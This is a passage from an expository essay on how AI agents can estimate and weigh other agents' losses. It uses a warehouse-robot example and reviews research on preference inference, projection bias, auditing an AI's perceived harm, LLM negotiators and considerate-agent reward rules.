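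A's mistake can also reinforce itself. If A now pushes harder for the slot, B may come to think it has only a 10% chance of success. Δ falls to 0 and B defends half the time, which A takes to mean the loss is only 1. B appears to mind less as A treats it worse, although the true loss is 10 throughout. To avoid this, A needs to estimate what B believes about A as well as B's rewards. In hypergame terms, A has to consider that B may be playing a different game.

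### Options that B does not have

B may also yield because it has no choice. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) illustrates the problem with a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because the flashy packaging caught her eye. She never noticed a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

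Suppose parked carts keep B away from the dock three quarters of the time, and B defends its slot in 88% of the remaining cases. A doesn't know about the carts, so it sees B defend 22% of the time and yield 78%. With β at 0.2, A calculates a loss of ln(0.22/0.78)/0.2, or about −6. It concludes that B would be better off without the slot, and puts the harm at zero when it is really 10. Raising A's harm aversion would not help, because A has missed the harm.

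Freedman and colleagues used simulations to measure how mistakes about a person's options affect a robot's performance. A simulated person chose the best available route across a grid containing lava, and a robot inferred the person's rewards from that choice while assuming a different set of available routes. The researchers divided the mistakes into five classes, according to how the two sets overlapped and whether the best route overall was available to the person. They then compared the robot's performance with that of a robot that knew the person's real options.

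The median loss was zero in every class, so the mistake often made no difference. But in one class the mean loss was 2.06, and the largest was 24.7. In the two most similar classes, the means were 0.23 and about zero. The large losses occurred when the best route was one the robot wrongly assumed existed, and the person also had routes the robot didn't know about. The person's choice could then be the worst route the robot was considering, so the robot inferred the opposite of the person's preferences.

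Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming people have too many options. If the assumed set includes everything the person can do, and the person has at least two options, the one they choose will normally be better than something else in the set. This doesn't protect B, because when the carts are in the way B has only one option. Yielding is worse for B than defending the slot, but A assumes B could do either and so infers the opposite. A also gets no sign of its mistake, whereas if it had wrongly assumed that B could not defend the slot, it would have discovered the error the first time B did so.

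### Estimating preferences from offers and language

Negotiators reveal their preferences through the deals they propose and what they say about them. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) combined both kinds of evidence. In its test, six agents running on GPT-4.1 negotiated over a new sports facility for up to 24 rounds. Each agent had private scores for the options on five issues and valued a deal at the sum of its scores for the options chosen. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to all six.

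For each opponent, the method keeps a list of hypotheses about how much each issue matters to the opponent and which options it prefers. It assumes that opponents start with high demands and gradually concede. An offer therefore makes a hypothesis more likely if, under that hypothesis, the offer is worth about as much to the opponent as the opponent is expected to demand in that round.

A language model also converts what the opponent says into simple statements, such as "prefers issue X". The probability of that statement under a hypothesis is issue X's share of the total weight. If one hypothesis gives issue X half the total weight and another gives all five issues equal weight, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2, so the statement multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis relative to the second by 2.5.

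Konishi and colleagues ran 500 negotiations with each method. The agreement rates below come from runs in which every agent used the method, and the errors are those of the agent leading the negotiation.

| Method | All six agreed | Mean squared error of estimated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Offers and language | 62% | 159 |
| Offers only | 56% | 189 |
| Language model guesses the scores directly | 32% | 163 |
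| No explicit estimates | 37% | – |

Adding language improved the estimates on average, but not for every opponent. The error for the environmental group fell from 324 to 201, while the error for the mayor rose from 112 to 159. Using offers alone also led slightly more often to deals accepted by at least five agents, including the two with a veto (92% against 89%).

Agreement rates are a poor guide to accuracy here. Guessing the scores directly was almost as accurate on average as the combined method, but led to about half as many full agreements. Konishi and colleagues suggest that the combined method led to more agreements because its accuracy varied less across opponents. The difference was small, though, with errors ranging from 99 to 217 for the combined method and from 96 to 238 for direct guessing.

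The language evidence also leaves scale undetermined, as softmax does when β is unknown. Multiplying all of an opponent's weights by ten leaves their ratios unchanged, so the probabilities of its statements don't change either. Any information about scale has to come from elsewhere, such as the assumption about what opponents demand in each round. The method also assumes that opponents are broadly truthful, which an assessor who asks agents about their losses can't take for granted.

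### Bounding the harm an AI believes it does

An auditor who wants to know why A took the slot has the reverse problem. The auditor can see what A does and what happens to B, and must infer how much harm A believes it is doing. Bellot and colleagues study this problem for outcomes that are either good (1) or bad (0). They assume that the AI is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision match the effects the auditor observes.

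Let p0 be the probability that B finishes its shift if A leaves the slot, and p1 the probability if A takes it. The perceived harm x is the probability, according to A's model, that B would finish if A left the slot but not if A took it. The auditor can't observe x directly, but x has to be consistent with p0 and p1. Given x, p0 and p1 determine the other probabilities in this table.

| | B finishes if A takes the slot | B stops if A takes the slot |
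|---|---|---|
| **B finishes if A leaves it** | p0 − x | x |
| **B stops if A leaves it** | p1 − p0 + x | 1 − p1 − x |

None of the four can be negative, so

max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ x ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1).

Every value in this range gives a valid table, so the auditor can't narrow it without further evidence. If B finishes 90% of its shifts when A leaves the slot and 40% when A takes it, A must believe that taking the slot harms B in 50% to 60% of cases. The width of the range is the smallest of p0, p1, 1 − p0 and 1 − p1, so it is never more than 0.5, and the range is narrow whenever either decision has a nearly certain result.

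Bellot and colleagues' theorem, as printed in June 2025, gives different bounds, from max(0, p0 + p1 − 1) to min(p0, p1). These are the limits for the top-left cell of the table, where B finishes either way. Their proof correctly reduces harm to the top-right cell but then mistakenly uses the formula for the top-left one. The conference version that July has the same bounds.

The error is clear if the two decisions are identical and B finishes 90% of the time, because the harm must then be zero but the printed lower bound is 0.8. It also appears with the two treatments discussed earlier, where 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with either treatment. The corrected range is 0% to 20%, as before, but the printed range of 30% to 50% excludes the true harm rates of 0% and 10%. Behaviour does still limit what a grounded AI can believe about the harm it does, so the paper's broader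 conclusion holds.

The bounds depend heavily on the assumption of grounding. If A's beliefs about p0 and p1 could each be off by 0.1, the range in the dock example widens from 50–60% to 30–70%. The assumption also prevents an auditor from using the bounds to tell whether A misjudged B's loss or gave it too little weight, because a grounded A cannot have misjudged how often B finishes its shift.

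Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has its own idea of a good outcome, which the auditor can't observe. In one of their examples, a medical AI agrees with at least 90% of the official test's healthy results, but may disagree with any of its other results. If we apply the same assumption to the dock, A agrees at least 90% of the time that B is fine when it finishes its shift, but may also think that B is fine when it stops. The perceived harm could then be anything from 0% to 64%. The auditor's figures could not rule out that A believes a robot with a flat battery is resting.

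## Testing whether an agent projects its own rewards onto others

When A's behaviour doesn't show what it believes about B, an auditor can ask A to estimate B's loss. To test for projection, the auditor then changes how much A would lose in B's place, keeps B and the evidence about B the same, and repeats the question. An unbiased estimate should not change.

Suppose A, which would lose 2 by missing a slot, reads B's battery log and estimates B's loss at 4. The auditor gives an identical copy of A a smaller battery, so that the copy would lose 6 by missing a slot. The copy reads the same log and estimates B's loss at 7. Under the projection formula, the estimate changes by α times the change in the observer's own loss. The estimate rose by 3 and the observer's own loss by 4, so α is 0.75. The auditor can detect projection without knowing B's true loss, because it cancels out of the calculation.

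The auditor has to change the agent's stakes, because comparing agents whose stakes already differ can mislead. In a 1977 experiment, researchers asked people to walk around wearing a large advertising board. People who agreed gave higher estimates of how many of their peers would agree than people who refused. Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues review many such findings in *Changing Places* (2013), but point out that people's own reactions can be legitimate evidence about others in a similar situation.

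The psychologist Robyn Dawes made this argument in 1989. Suppose a woman initially thinks that any rate of agreement from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If she then agrees to wear the board, her own choice is one observation, and it raises her best estimate of the rate to two thirds. If she refuses, her estimate falls to one third. The estimates of people who agree and people who refuse would therefore differ by 33 points even if everyone reasoned perfectly. A stake that the auditor assigns at random carries no information about B, so an agent that knows the assignment was random has no such reason to change its estimate.

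### Why the test needs predictions

The auditor cannot use A's choices in place of its estimates in this test, because an estimated loss of 10 with a weight of 0.2 leads to the same choices as an estimated loss of 2 with a weight of 1. By varying A's gain, the auditor can find that A takes the slot whenever it would gain more than 2, but this gives only the product of the estimate and the weight.

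The auditor could separate what A believes about B's rewards from how much A cares about them by asking A to predict how much work B would give up to keep the slot, and rewarding A for accuracy. If the answer has no effect on B, A's best answer depends only on what it believes. An answer of 10 implies that A gives B's rewards a weight of 2/10, or 0.2, and an answer of 2 implies a weight of 1.

In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, human participants alternated between choosing how to divide small payoffs with another player and predicting what another player would choose. Their choices showed that most gave a stranger's payoff some weight, but gave their own about nine times as much. When predicting, they made a separate mistake, initially expecting others to dislike being behind more than being ahead. The choosers actually disliked being ahead more.

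An agent can also estimate another agent's rewards correctly and then fail to use the estimate. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) gave language-model negotiators information about their partner's preferences. The negotiators often identified the partner's priorities early and explicitly, but failed to trade concessions on minor issues for gains on the issues they cared about most. The first concrete figures mentioned strongly influenced the result. Using the information would have served the negotiators' own interests, so low concern for the partner doesn't explain the failure. An auditor who sees A predict a loss of 10 and then take the slot should check whether A used its prediction before concluding that A doesn't care.

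### Fresh and tired workers

Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch changed people's stakes by tiring them out. They recruited 1,566 people online for a tedious task, counting how often a symbol appeared in a grid of 150 characters. Each round took about 75 seconds. Some workers did 5 rounds and others did 20 before stating how many more they would do for a bonus. A random draw then set the number of extra rounds on offer. If that number was below a worker's stated limit, the worker had to do the rounds and received the full bonus. This gave workers a reason to answer honestly. Those who had done 5 rounds were willing to do 10.6 more per dollar, while those who had done 20 were willing to do 6.8.

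Of the 1,566 participants, 666 guessed these averages and earned 50 cents for each guess within 5 rounds of the truth. They also did 20 rounds of the same task themselves, so the researchers could ask for their guesses while they were fresh or tired.

| State of the person guessing | Guess about fresh workers (true figure 10.6) | Guess about tired workers (true figure 6.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 10.8 | 10.2 |
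| Tired | 8.4 | 6.7 |

People accurately guessed workers' willingness to work when both were fresh or both were tired. But fresh people overestimated tired workers' willingness by 50%, and tired people underestimated fresh workers' willingness by 21%. Fresh people thought a tired worker would do about 31 more rounds for $3, when the average was about 20. A rested manager who made this mistake would underestimate how hard an extra shift would be for a tired employee.

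Projection probably doesn't account for the whole 50%. Fresh people had not yet done 20 rounds, so they may not have known how tiring the task would become. If projection is equally strong in both directions, it explains about 21 points of the error and this uncertainty explains the other 29.

Ignorance doesn't explain the tired group's guesses well, because they had been fresh themselves a few minutes earlier. One group guessed accurately about fresh workers while fresh, then answered the same question again after 15 more rounds. Although they now had more experience of the task, they lowered their guesses by about 19%, and the number of guesses close enough to earn the bonus fell by 26%.

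However, the evidence for the tired group's error is weaker than the evidence for the fresh group's. The 8.4 comes from people who had made no earlier guess. Another group guessed about tired workers while fresh, then about fresh workers once tired. They put fresh workers at 11.2, slightly too high, possibly because they stayed close to their first answer. With all the groups combined, the difference between fresh and tired people's guesses about fresh workers is only just statistically significant.

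Information projection could also contribute, because tired people may have learned how dull the task was and assumed that fresh workers knew it too. But it can't easily explain the mistakes of fresh people, who had no extra information to project.

People who at least once called themselves extremely confident later revised their first guess by 27% on average, compared with 15% for everyone else. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch suggest that strong projection causes both the error in the first guess and the confidence, because people who think others are like them believe they have good evidence about others.

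### Owners and buyers

Giving people an object changes their stake in it without requiring them to do tiring work. People usually demand more to give up an object than they would have paid to get it, which economists call the *endowment effect*. In *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers*, Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000) gave mugs to a random half of the students in several university classes. Owners stated the lowest price they would accept, buyers stated the highest price they would pay, and each group guessed the other group's average.

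| | First study (61 students) | Second study (43 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' lowest selling price | $5.40 | $6.37 |
| Buyers' guess of that price | $4.06 | $4.39 |
| Buyers' highest purchase price | $1.56 | $1.85 |
| Owners' guess of that price | $2.93 | $3.93 |

Both groups guessed too close to their own valuations. Applying the projection formula to these averages gives an α of about 0.35 in the first study and 0.45 in the second, and α is nearly the same for owners as for buyers.

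In the second study, half the students could earn $2 for a guess within 50 cents of the truth. Their average error was $1.87, compared with $2.28 for the others, but the difference was not significant. In the first study, students who had learned about the endowment effect in class, from a very similar mug experiment, guessed no more accurately than students who had not. These groups were small, so payment or teaching could still have a modest effect.

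The mistakes cost participants money in a third study, in which students acted as agents for a buyer. Each agent had $10 to make a single offer for a mug and kept the change if the owner accepted. Agents offered $4.92 on average, while owners wanted $6.83, and only 19% of the offers succeeded. The agents earned an average of 75 cents, but would have averaged $2.15 by offering $6.50. In a fourth study, owners and agents whose deals had failed rated the other person's greed as a more likely explanation than the effect of owning a mug. Someone who underestimates a loss may therefore also dismiss the victim's complaint about it.

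Van Boven and colleagues think that such estimates involve two steps. People first imagine how they would react in the other person's situation, and then adjust for how they differ from that person. People often get the first step wrong too, but the projection formula assumes they get it right, because u_i is what the observer would really get in the other's place. Agents without a mug imagined that they would sell one for $5.06, while agents who had just received a mug said $5.91. Those with a mug also made higher offers, $6.24 against $5.36. But their direct estimates of the owner's price were only slightly higher, $5.35 against $4.90, and this difference was not significant.

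A later experiment with 76 students compared chocolate bars with highlighter pens. The students' guesses were off by about twice as much for chocolate, which Van Boven and colleagues attribute to stronger emotions. But the real difference between owners' and buyers' prices was also about twice as large, at $1.46 for chocolate and $0.69 for highlighters. Owners' guesses imply an α of about 0.8 for both objects, so their larger errors for chocolate don't necessarily mean that they projected more. For buyers, α rises from about 0.8 for highlighters to nearly 1 for chocolate, so emotion may have made them project more.

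A person's own state can also change their judgement of harm. In the four experiments of *What Constitutes Torture?*, people feeling a mild form of the pain that an interrogation technique causes were more likely to call the technique torture. The techniques included exposure to cold and sleep deprivation, according to Carnegie Mellon University. People in pain may have overestimated the suffering, comfortable people may have underestimated it, or both. Such a shift shows that at least some of the judgements are wrong, but finding out which ones requires a true figure to compare them with, such as the workers' and owners' own answers.

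These experiments don't show that everyone projects about everything. *Inferring Hidden Motives* found no significant projection of attitudes towards sharing, and its participants saw a series of real choices by the people they were predicting. Fatigue and ownership are temporary states, and people may find it hard to imagine not being in them.

### An audit of language-model negotiators

Li, Chen and colleagues ran the projection test on language models in *Mind or Message?* (September 2026). They wrote 40 negotiation scenarios about a job offer or a supplier contract. Each scenario had five issues, and each side had a private table showing how many points each issue was worth to it. On one issue, both sides wanted the same outcome. Models from two families negotiated each scenario in both roles, once with instructions to be honest about their priorities and once with permission to mislead,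 which produced 160 pairs, or dyads.

The researchers then froze the transcripts and asked a model nine versions of their questions about each negotiator's partner, for 2,880 probes in total. Changing a negotiator's own payoffs at this point would have made its earlier moves stop making sense, so for the projection test they gave the transcript to a reader that had not taken part but had its own stake in such deals. The reader's payoffs matched the partner's priorities in one version and inverted them in the other.

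Readers with matching payoffs identified the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time, while readers with inverted payoffs did so 51.6% of the time. The transcripts were identical, so the 15-point difference (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 19.1) came from the reader's own payoffs.

For comparison, models answering as the negotiators identified the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, against 20% for a random pick among the five issues. Outside readers whose payoffs had not been altered scored 53.8%. The shift therefore came mostly from matching readers doing better because the partner happened to be like them. Li and colleagues warn that a benchmark whose characters share the model's preferences will overstate how well the model understands other minds.

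Other changes had less effect. Accuracy was 5.3 points higher when the partner's messages were assertive in tone than when they were accommodating. Describing the partner as senior instead of junior did not change accuracy about its top priority, although readers expected a senior partner to hold out for slightly more.

Models were better at working out what the partner believed about them. They matched the partner's stated belief 72.5% of the time, even though that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. Both sides could use the same conversation to answer this question, whereas the partner's real priorities were hidden.

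Stated confidence barely tracked accuracy. It averaged 0.537 when the answer about the top priority was right and 0.520 when it was wrong, and it always stayed between 0.35 and 0.65. An agent that used these figures to decide when to be careful would get almost no warning of its mistakes.

The models reached agreement in 96.2% of the negotiations, but only 0.7% of the deals, or one in 154, were *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other deal would have made one side better off without making the other worse off. The average deal lost 20.5% of the value available to the two sides together. In 76.6% of deals, the models missed the best outcome on the issue where they wanted the same thing. Human negotiators also tend to assume a conflict where there is none.

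To put these figures in context, Li and colleagues averaged over every deal that both sides would have accepted.

| | Models' deals | Random acceptable deal |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimal | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Shared interest missed | 76.6% | 75.2% |

The models lost somewhat less value than a random acceptable deal would have. On the other two measures, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Permission to mislead explains little of the poor performance, because models instructed to be honest still lost 19.5% of the value.

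The evidence that inaccurate estimates caused the bad deals is weaker. The half of the dyads with more accurate estimates missed the shared interest in 73.3% of deals, compared with 81.2% for the other half, but lost almost as much value overall. Li and colleagues measured accuracy after the negotiations and did not manipulate it, so they present the link only as an association.

The scenarios were also artificial and very regular, and the audit covered only two model families. A single model answered all 2,880 probes, so the projection result describes only that model. The shift did appear in all four combinations of negotiating model and role, ranging from 13.8 to 17.5 points. The answers are stated estimates, which may differ from whatever guided the models' moves in the negotiation.

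Dawes's objection also applies here. A reader that doesn't know its payoffs were assigned independently of the partner's could reasonably treat its own payoffs as weak evidence about what people in such deals want. Telling the reader how the payoffs were assigned would rule out this explanation.

The audit is also limited as a test of assessing harm. Because every table added up to 100 points, it tested whether models could identify which issues mattered most to the partner, but not whether they could estimate how much the partner stood to lose compared with themselves. A model could identify every priority correctly and still make A's original mistake at the dock.

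### Whether concern for others arises by default

Some researchers have suggested that the same tendency to treat others like itself might lead an agent to care about them. Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, starts from the fact that an agent can't experience the reward of every possible situation, so it has to learn a *reward model*, which predicts reward from the agent's internal representation of a situation. The representations of eating and of watching someone else eat probably overlap, because it would be wasteful to store every concept separately for itself and others. The reward model may therefore assign some value to another's meal, even if the agent has only received reward from its own.

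Millidge expects this effect to be stronger between similar agents. As evidence that empathy is widespread in mammals, he cites rats that refuse to pull a lever for food when pulling it also gives another rat a painful shock.

In *Against empathy-by-default*, Steven Byrnes (2024) argues that learning would quickly remove the effect. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu may expect to love feta, but only until the first bite. Similarly, an agent that expects a reward from someone else's meal doesn't get one, and the error corrects its reward model.

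Suppose A has learned from its own missed slots, and its reward model predicts −2 when A sees B miss one. A's actual reward is 0. If each observed miss removes a tenth of the remaining error, the prediction shrinks to about −0.24 after 20 misses. B's true reward of −10 doesn't affect the prediction, because A never receives it. The correction therefore removes A's accidental concern for B without teaching A anything about B's loss.

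Byrnes concedes that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged. He also accepts that thoughts about one's own happiness and another's permanently share some concepts, and that people simulate others' feelings by default. But he disputes that this overlap produces a lasting motive to help. Adults do have such motives, so he thinks evolution must have added a specific mechanism. In an exchange with Millidge, he suggested that the brain might detect when it is simulating someone else and withhold the error signal.

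Millidge conceded in that exchange that strong optimisation would probably remove the effect, and that people often become less empathetic with repeated exposure. He still hopes that developers could strengthen the initial signal before it disappears. To test this, researchers could measure an agent's response to others' outcomes throughout training. If Byrnes is right, the response should fade as the agent learns that those outcomes bring it no reward.

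The simulations in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) fit the distinction between understanding and motivation. The agents had to keep an internal state, such as an energy level, within healthy limits. In three simple environments, agents did not help a partner when they could only observe its state. They helped only when the partner's distress directly affected their own state. This connection was built in, so the result doesn't show whether it could arise through learning.

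In a follow-up, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), agents inferred a partner's internal state from its outward expressions. Each agent assumed that its partner expressed its states as it would itself, much as the agents of Mohamed and colleagues apply their own reward model to others by design. This works if the two agents are built alike, but an agent would misread a partner whose expressions meant something different.

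### Assuming that others have nothing to lose

Projection exaggerates the similarity between agents, but people can also underestimate it. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Dehumanisation errors* that people who deny others a mind like their own often misunderstand them as well as mistreat them. For example, people see rival groups as more uniform and better organised than they are. He also says that torturers extract less true information than conventional interrogators. Armstrong uses "empathy" to mean insight into another agent, not sympathy for it, so he counts dehumanisation as a failure to learn what others value.

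Armstrong also holds that behaviour alone does not determine an agent's goals, so it is unclear what makes one interpretation of them wrong. He answers that people interpret one another in broadly similar ways, and that these interpretations tend to agree with how people see their own goals. An error is a departure from that shared understanding, which leaves some uncertainty wherever people's interpretations differ. The standard is harder to apply to a warehouse robot, because people have much less of a shared understanding of its goals.

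An agent that assumes others have nothing to lose would pass the projection test. If A estimates B's loss at zero regardless of the log, changing A's own battery won't change its estimate. The auditor therefore needs a second test that keeps A's stake fixed and changes the evidence about B, for example with a new log showing that B would lose 6 instead of 10.

| How A estimates B's loss | Change in estimate when A's own loss rises from 2 to 6 | Change in estimate when B's loss falls from 10 to 6 |
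|---|---|---|
| Accurately | 0 | −4 |
| With projection, α = 0.75 | +3 | −1 |
| Assumes B has nothing to lose | 0 | 0 |

An agent that dismisses B's loss looks just as unbiased as an accurate one until the auditor changes the log.

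## Choosing an action when others' rewards are uncertain

An agent that passes both tests may still be unsure how much another agent stands to lose. A's evidence about B might fit a loss of 2 and a loss of 10 equally well, and A has to choose an action before it can find out which is right. A could act as if one figure were correct, or it could give each a probability.

In the dock example, A takes the slot if it guesses that B would lose 2. If A instead gives losses of 2 and 10 a probability of one half each, the expected harm is 6, which is more than A's gain of 5, so A leaves the slot. A takes the slot only if it thinks the probability of the larger loss is below 3/8. The choice is harder when A doesn't know whether B would gain or lose, because there are several reasonable ways to combine the possibilities.

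### Three rules for considerate agents

In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) proposed three rules for a learning agent that shares its surroundings with others. The agent finishes its task first, and the others then use whatever it leaves behind. The agent assigns a probability P(V) to each *value function* V on a list of possible ones, where V(s) is the total reward that someone can expect from state s onwards.

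When the agent finishes in state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus γcF(s′). Here γ is the discount factor, and c is the *caring coefficient*, which sets how much the others count. F can take three forms:

- **Average:** F(s′) = Σ P(V)·V(s′).
- **Worst case:** F(s′) is the lowest V(s′) among all the value functions with a probability above zero.
- **Losses only:** F(s′) = Σ P(V)·min(V(s′), V(s0)), where s0 is the initial state.

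The losses-only rule penalizes the agent for leaving others worse off than they were at the start, but doesn't reward it for leaving them better off. The baseline is this starting state, not what would have happened otherwise.

All three rules compare what others can expect from different final states. Because of potential shaping, behaviour alone does not determine those differences, so the value functions must come partly from other sources. Alamdari and colleagues mention simulation and crowdsourcing as possibilities, but they don't solve the problem of obtaining realistic probabilities, and they warn that an agent with inaccurate probabilities may do harm. An agent could also avoid the penalty by never finishing, but Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen under the average rule if every step gives the agent a negative reward, it doesn't discount the future, and it has some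 way to finish.

In the 2022 version of the paper, Alamdari and colleagues tested the average rule in a simulated kitchen. They compared it with ignoring the next cook and with a method adapted from Krakovna and colleagues, in which the agent assumes it will be the next cook. Each cell shows the extra steps for the agent and then for the next cook.

| Task | Ignores the next cook | Imagines itself as the next cook | Uses the next cook's values |
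|---|---|---|---|
| Salad: an open fridge spoils the food | 0, task impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanuts: the next cook is allergic | 0, task impossible | 1, task impossible | 2, 0 |
| Salt: the next cook is shorter | 0, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies: the oven needs preheating | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

An agent that imagines itself as the next cook chooses well when the two are alike. When they differ, it can make mistakes by projecting its own needs onto the next cook. An agent without allergies only wipes the kitchen down after using peanuts, even though the next cook needs it disinfected. A tall agent puts the salt on a high shelf, where a shorter cook may not be able to reach it. In the peanut task, the mistake is as bad for the next cook as if the agent hadn't considered them at all.

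The agent knew the next cook's value function exactly in these tasks, so the results show the benefit of correct values but not how well the rules handle uncertainty. In another experiment, the agent had to leave a key in one of three places without knowing which of five other agents would need it next. With c at 1, it chose the nearest place, which only two of the five could reach. With c at 5, it walked further, to a place that four could reach, and with c at 25, it walked further still, to a place that all five could reach.

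The three rules also led to different choices when six agents with different entrances shared a doll. Under the average rule, the agent left the doll near the majority. Under the worst-case rule, it minimised the distance to whoever was furthest away. Under the losses-only rule, it left the doll where it had found it, because moving it would have made one of the six worse off.

Raising c, the weight an agent gives to others' rewards, does not always improve the total outcome. In a game from the 2021 version, two agents needed the same key. An agent that kept the key scored −24 and left the other with −123. Returning it lowered the agent's score by 1 and raised the other's by 90, so any c above 1/90 was enough to make the agent return it. With c above 1, the agent also let the other go first, which lowered its own score by 8 and raised the other's by 8, leaving the total unchanged. In another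 example, an agent with c at 10 gave up 50 points to build a fence around a neighbour's garden, although someone walking through the garden would have reduced the neighbour's score by only 20. The fence also forced a third agent to take a longer route.

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) later presented the same formulas as a way for an AI system to account for people with different values. The paper suggests that members of a group could vote to combine their value functions into one.

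### Comparing the rules on one choice

Suppose that if A acts, B will either gain 10 or lose 10, and A thinks these are equally likely. If A does nothing, both get 0. A knows its own gain from acting, which is 3 in one version of the case and 6 in the other. With c = 1 and no discounting, the rules give these scores for acting.

| Rule | Effect on B that A counts | Score if A gains 3 | Score if A gains 6 |
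|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 3: acts | 6: acts |
| Losses only | −5 | −2: does nothing | 1: acts |
| Worst case | −10 | −7: does nothing | −4: does nothing |

Under the average rule, B's possible gain cancels its possible loss, so A counts no harm even though it has a 50% chance of harming B by 10 units.

The reason is the shape of the harm formula. If x is the change in B's reward, the harm is max(0, −x), which is flat for gains and rises for losses. A function that bends upwards like this is *convex*, and for any convex function, the average of its values is at least as high as its value at the average. Therefore

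E[max(0, −x)] ≥ max(0, −E[x]).

In this case the left side is 5 and the right side is 0. An agent that averages B's possible rewards before calculating the harm can understate the expected harm but never overstate it. If B loses l with probability p and otherwise gains g, the understatement is the smaller of pl and (1 − p)g. It disappears when A is sure that B will lose, which is why the order of the steps made no difference in the dock example.

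The average rule is still a sensible way to pursue both agents' total reward. Acting raises that total by 3 or 6 on average, so an agent that weighs B's gains and losses equally should act. But an average of zero should not be reported as no harm.

The losses-only figure of 5 is correct on average only if A's probabilities are correct. If they are wrong, the rule can cause the same false alarms as noisy estimates do.

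The worst-case rule ignores probabilities. If the chance that B loses 10 falls to 1%, the expected harm falls to 0.1, but A still counts a harm of 10. Alamdari and colleagues suggest the rule for avoiding rare disasters. It makes most sense when a loss would be irreversible and nobody can estimate its probability.

It can also fail to prevent harm, because it uses the lowest value rather than the largest loss. Suppose A thinks it possible that B is already in serious trouble, at −50 whatever A does. The lowest value is then −50 whether or not A acts, so A acts for any gain, even though acting may leave B 10 worse off. Using the largest loss relative to the baseline would avoid this.

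### What learning B's reward is worth

A could also find out more before it acts. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the value of information in the standard way, as the best expected result with a piece of information minus the best expected result without it. Suppose A uses the losses-only rule and can learn for certain whether B would gain or lose.

| A's gain | Best result without knowing | Best result after learning | Value of learning |
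|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, by doing nothing | ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 6 − 5 = 1, by acting | ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3 | 2 |

After learning the answer, A acts if B would gain and does nothing if B would lose. When A's gain is 3, it can take opportunities it would otherwise have passed up, and when the gain is 6, it avoids harm it would otherwise have risked.

For any gain g between 0 and 10, the value of the answer is the smaller of g/2 and 5 − g/2. It peaks at 2.5 when g is 5, where A is indifferent between acting and not acting. It falls to zero when g is 0 or 10, where the answer would not improve A's choice. So A should investigate most carefully when a decision is close, not whenever it is unsure.

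A's estimate can understate what the information is worth to both agents. When A would gain 3, learning the answer gives A an extra 1.5 on average and B an extra 5, because A now acts whenever B would benefit. The losses-only rule leaves out B's gain, so A would refuse to give up 2 for information that is worth 6.5 to them together. If A used the average rule, it would count B's gains too, but it would also act without asking, so the information would be worth 3.5 to it.

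Imperfect evidence is worth less than perfect evidence. If it is right 80% of the time, its value drops from 1.5 to 0.5 when A gains 3, and from 2 to 1 when A gains 6. If it is right less than 60% of the time, it is worth nothing in either case, because A would make the same choice whatever the evidence showed. When the evidence is B's own report, its accuracy also depends on whether B has a reason to lie.

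B may not know its own reward either. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that under broad conditions, an agent gains on average by refining its values before it acts. They also show that when one side in a bargain does this, both can benefit. Giving B time to work out what it wants could therefore be more useful than studying its past choices.

### Agents that put themselves in another's place

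Some researchers avoid needing a list of value functions by having an agent use its own rewards to judge other agents' situations. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) built an early version in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*. Their agent learns the value of its own situation in the usual way. It then imagines swapping places with another agent, uses its own values to judge that position, and chooses actions by a weighted average of the two estimates. A *selfishness* parameter sets the weight on the value of its own situation.

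In one test, a robot shared a room with a cat, and a collision could injure either one. Less selfish robots injured the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived for less time, partly because an injured cat left the room and could no longer hurt the robot. In another test, a robot and a person collected batteries, each worth less to its owner than the one before. A robot that weighted both sides equally shared the batteries most evenly.

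In the battery test, swapping places let the robot work out that a person with no batteries would value the next one more, because it could see how many the person had. Similarly, A would estimate B's loss at the dock better if it imagined having B's nearly flat battery as well as B's place in the queue. But the method can't detect differences in taste. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may like being plugged into a wall socket, while a cat would not.

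They describe their method as a form of the golden rule, treating others as you would like them to treat you. They also suggest a "silver rule" version, in which the agent projects only its negative rewards onto others. That version would resemble the losses-only rule. An agent would also have to learn others' rewards to treat them as they themselves would like.

Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2024), in *EMOTE*, relaxed the assumption that both agents like the same things. Someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice can understand a liquorice lover by imagining that the liquorice is chocolate. Their agent learns to make such substitutions by watching another agent's choices. It looks for an imagined situation in which it would have acted as the other did, then applies its own values to that situation.

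In a game where the agents could harm each other, a selfish agent harmed the other in 50% of episodes, while agents using two versions of the new method did so in 24% and 17%. The margins of error were between 10 and 15 percentage points. The method assumes that each agent values its favourite things about as much as the other values theirs. It could reveal that B wants the slot when A wants something else, but because it would measure B's loss on A's scale, it could miss the difference between 2 and 10.

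### Cooperation without seeing others' rewards

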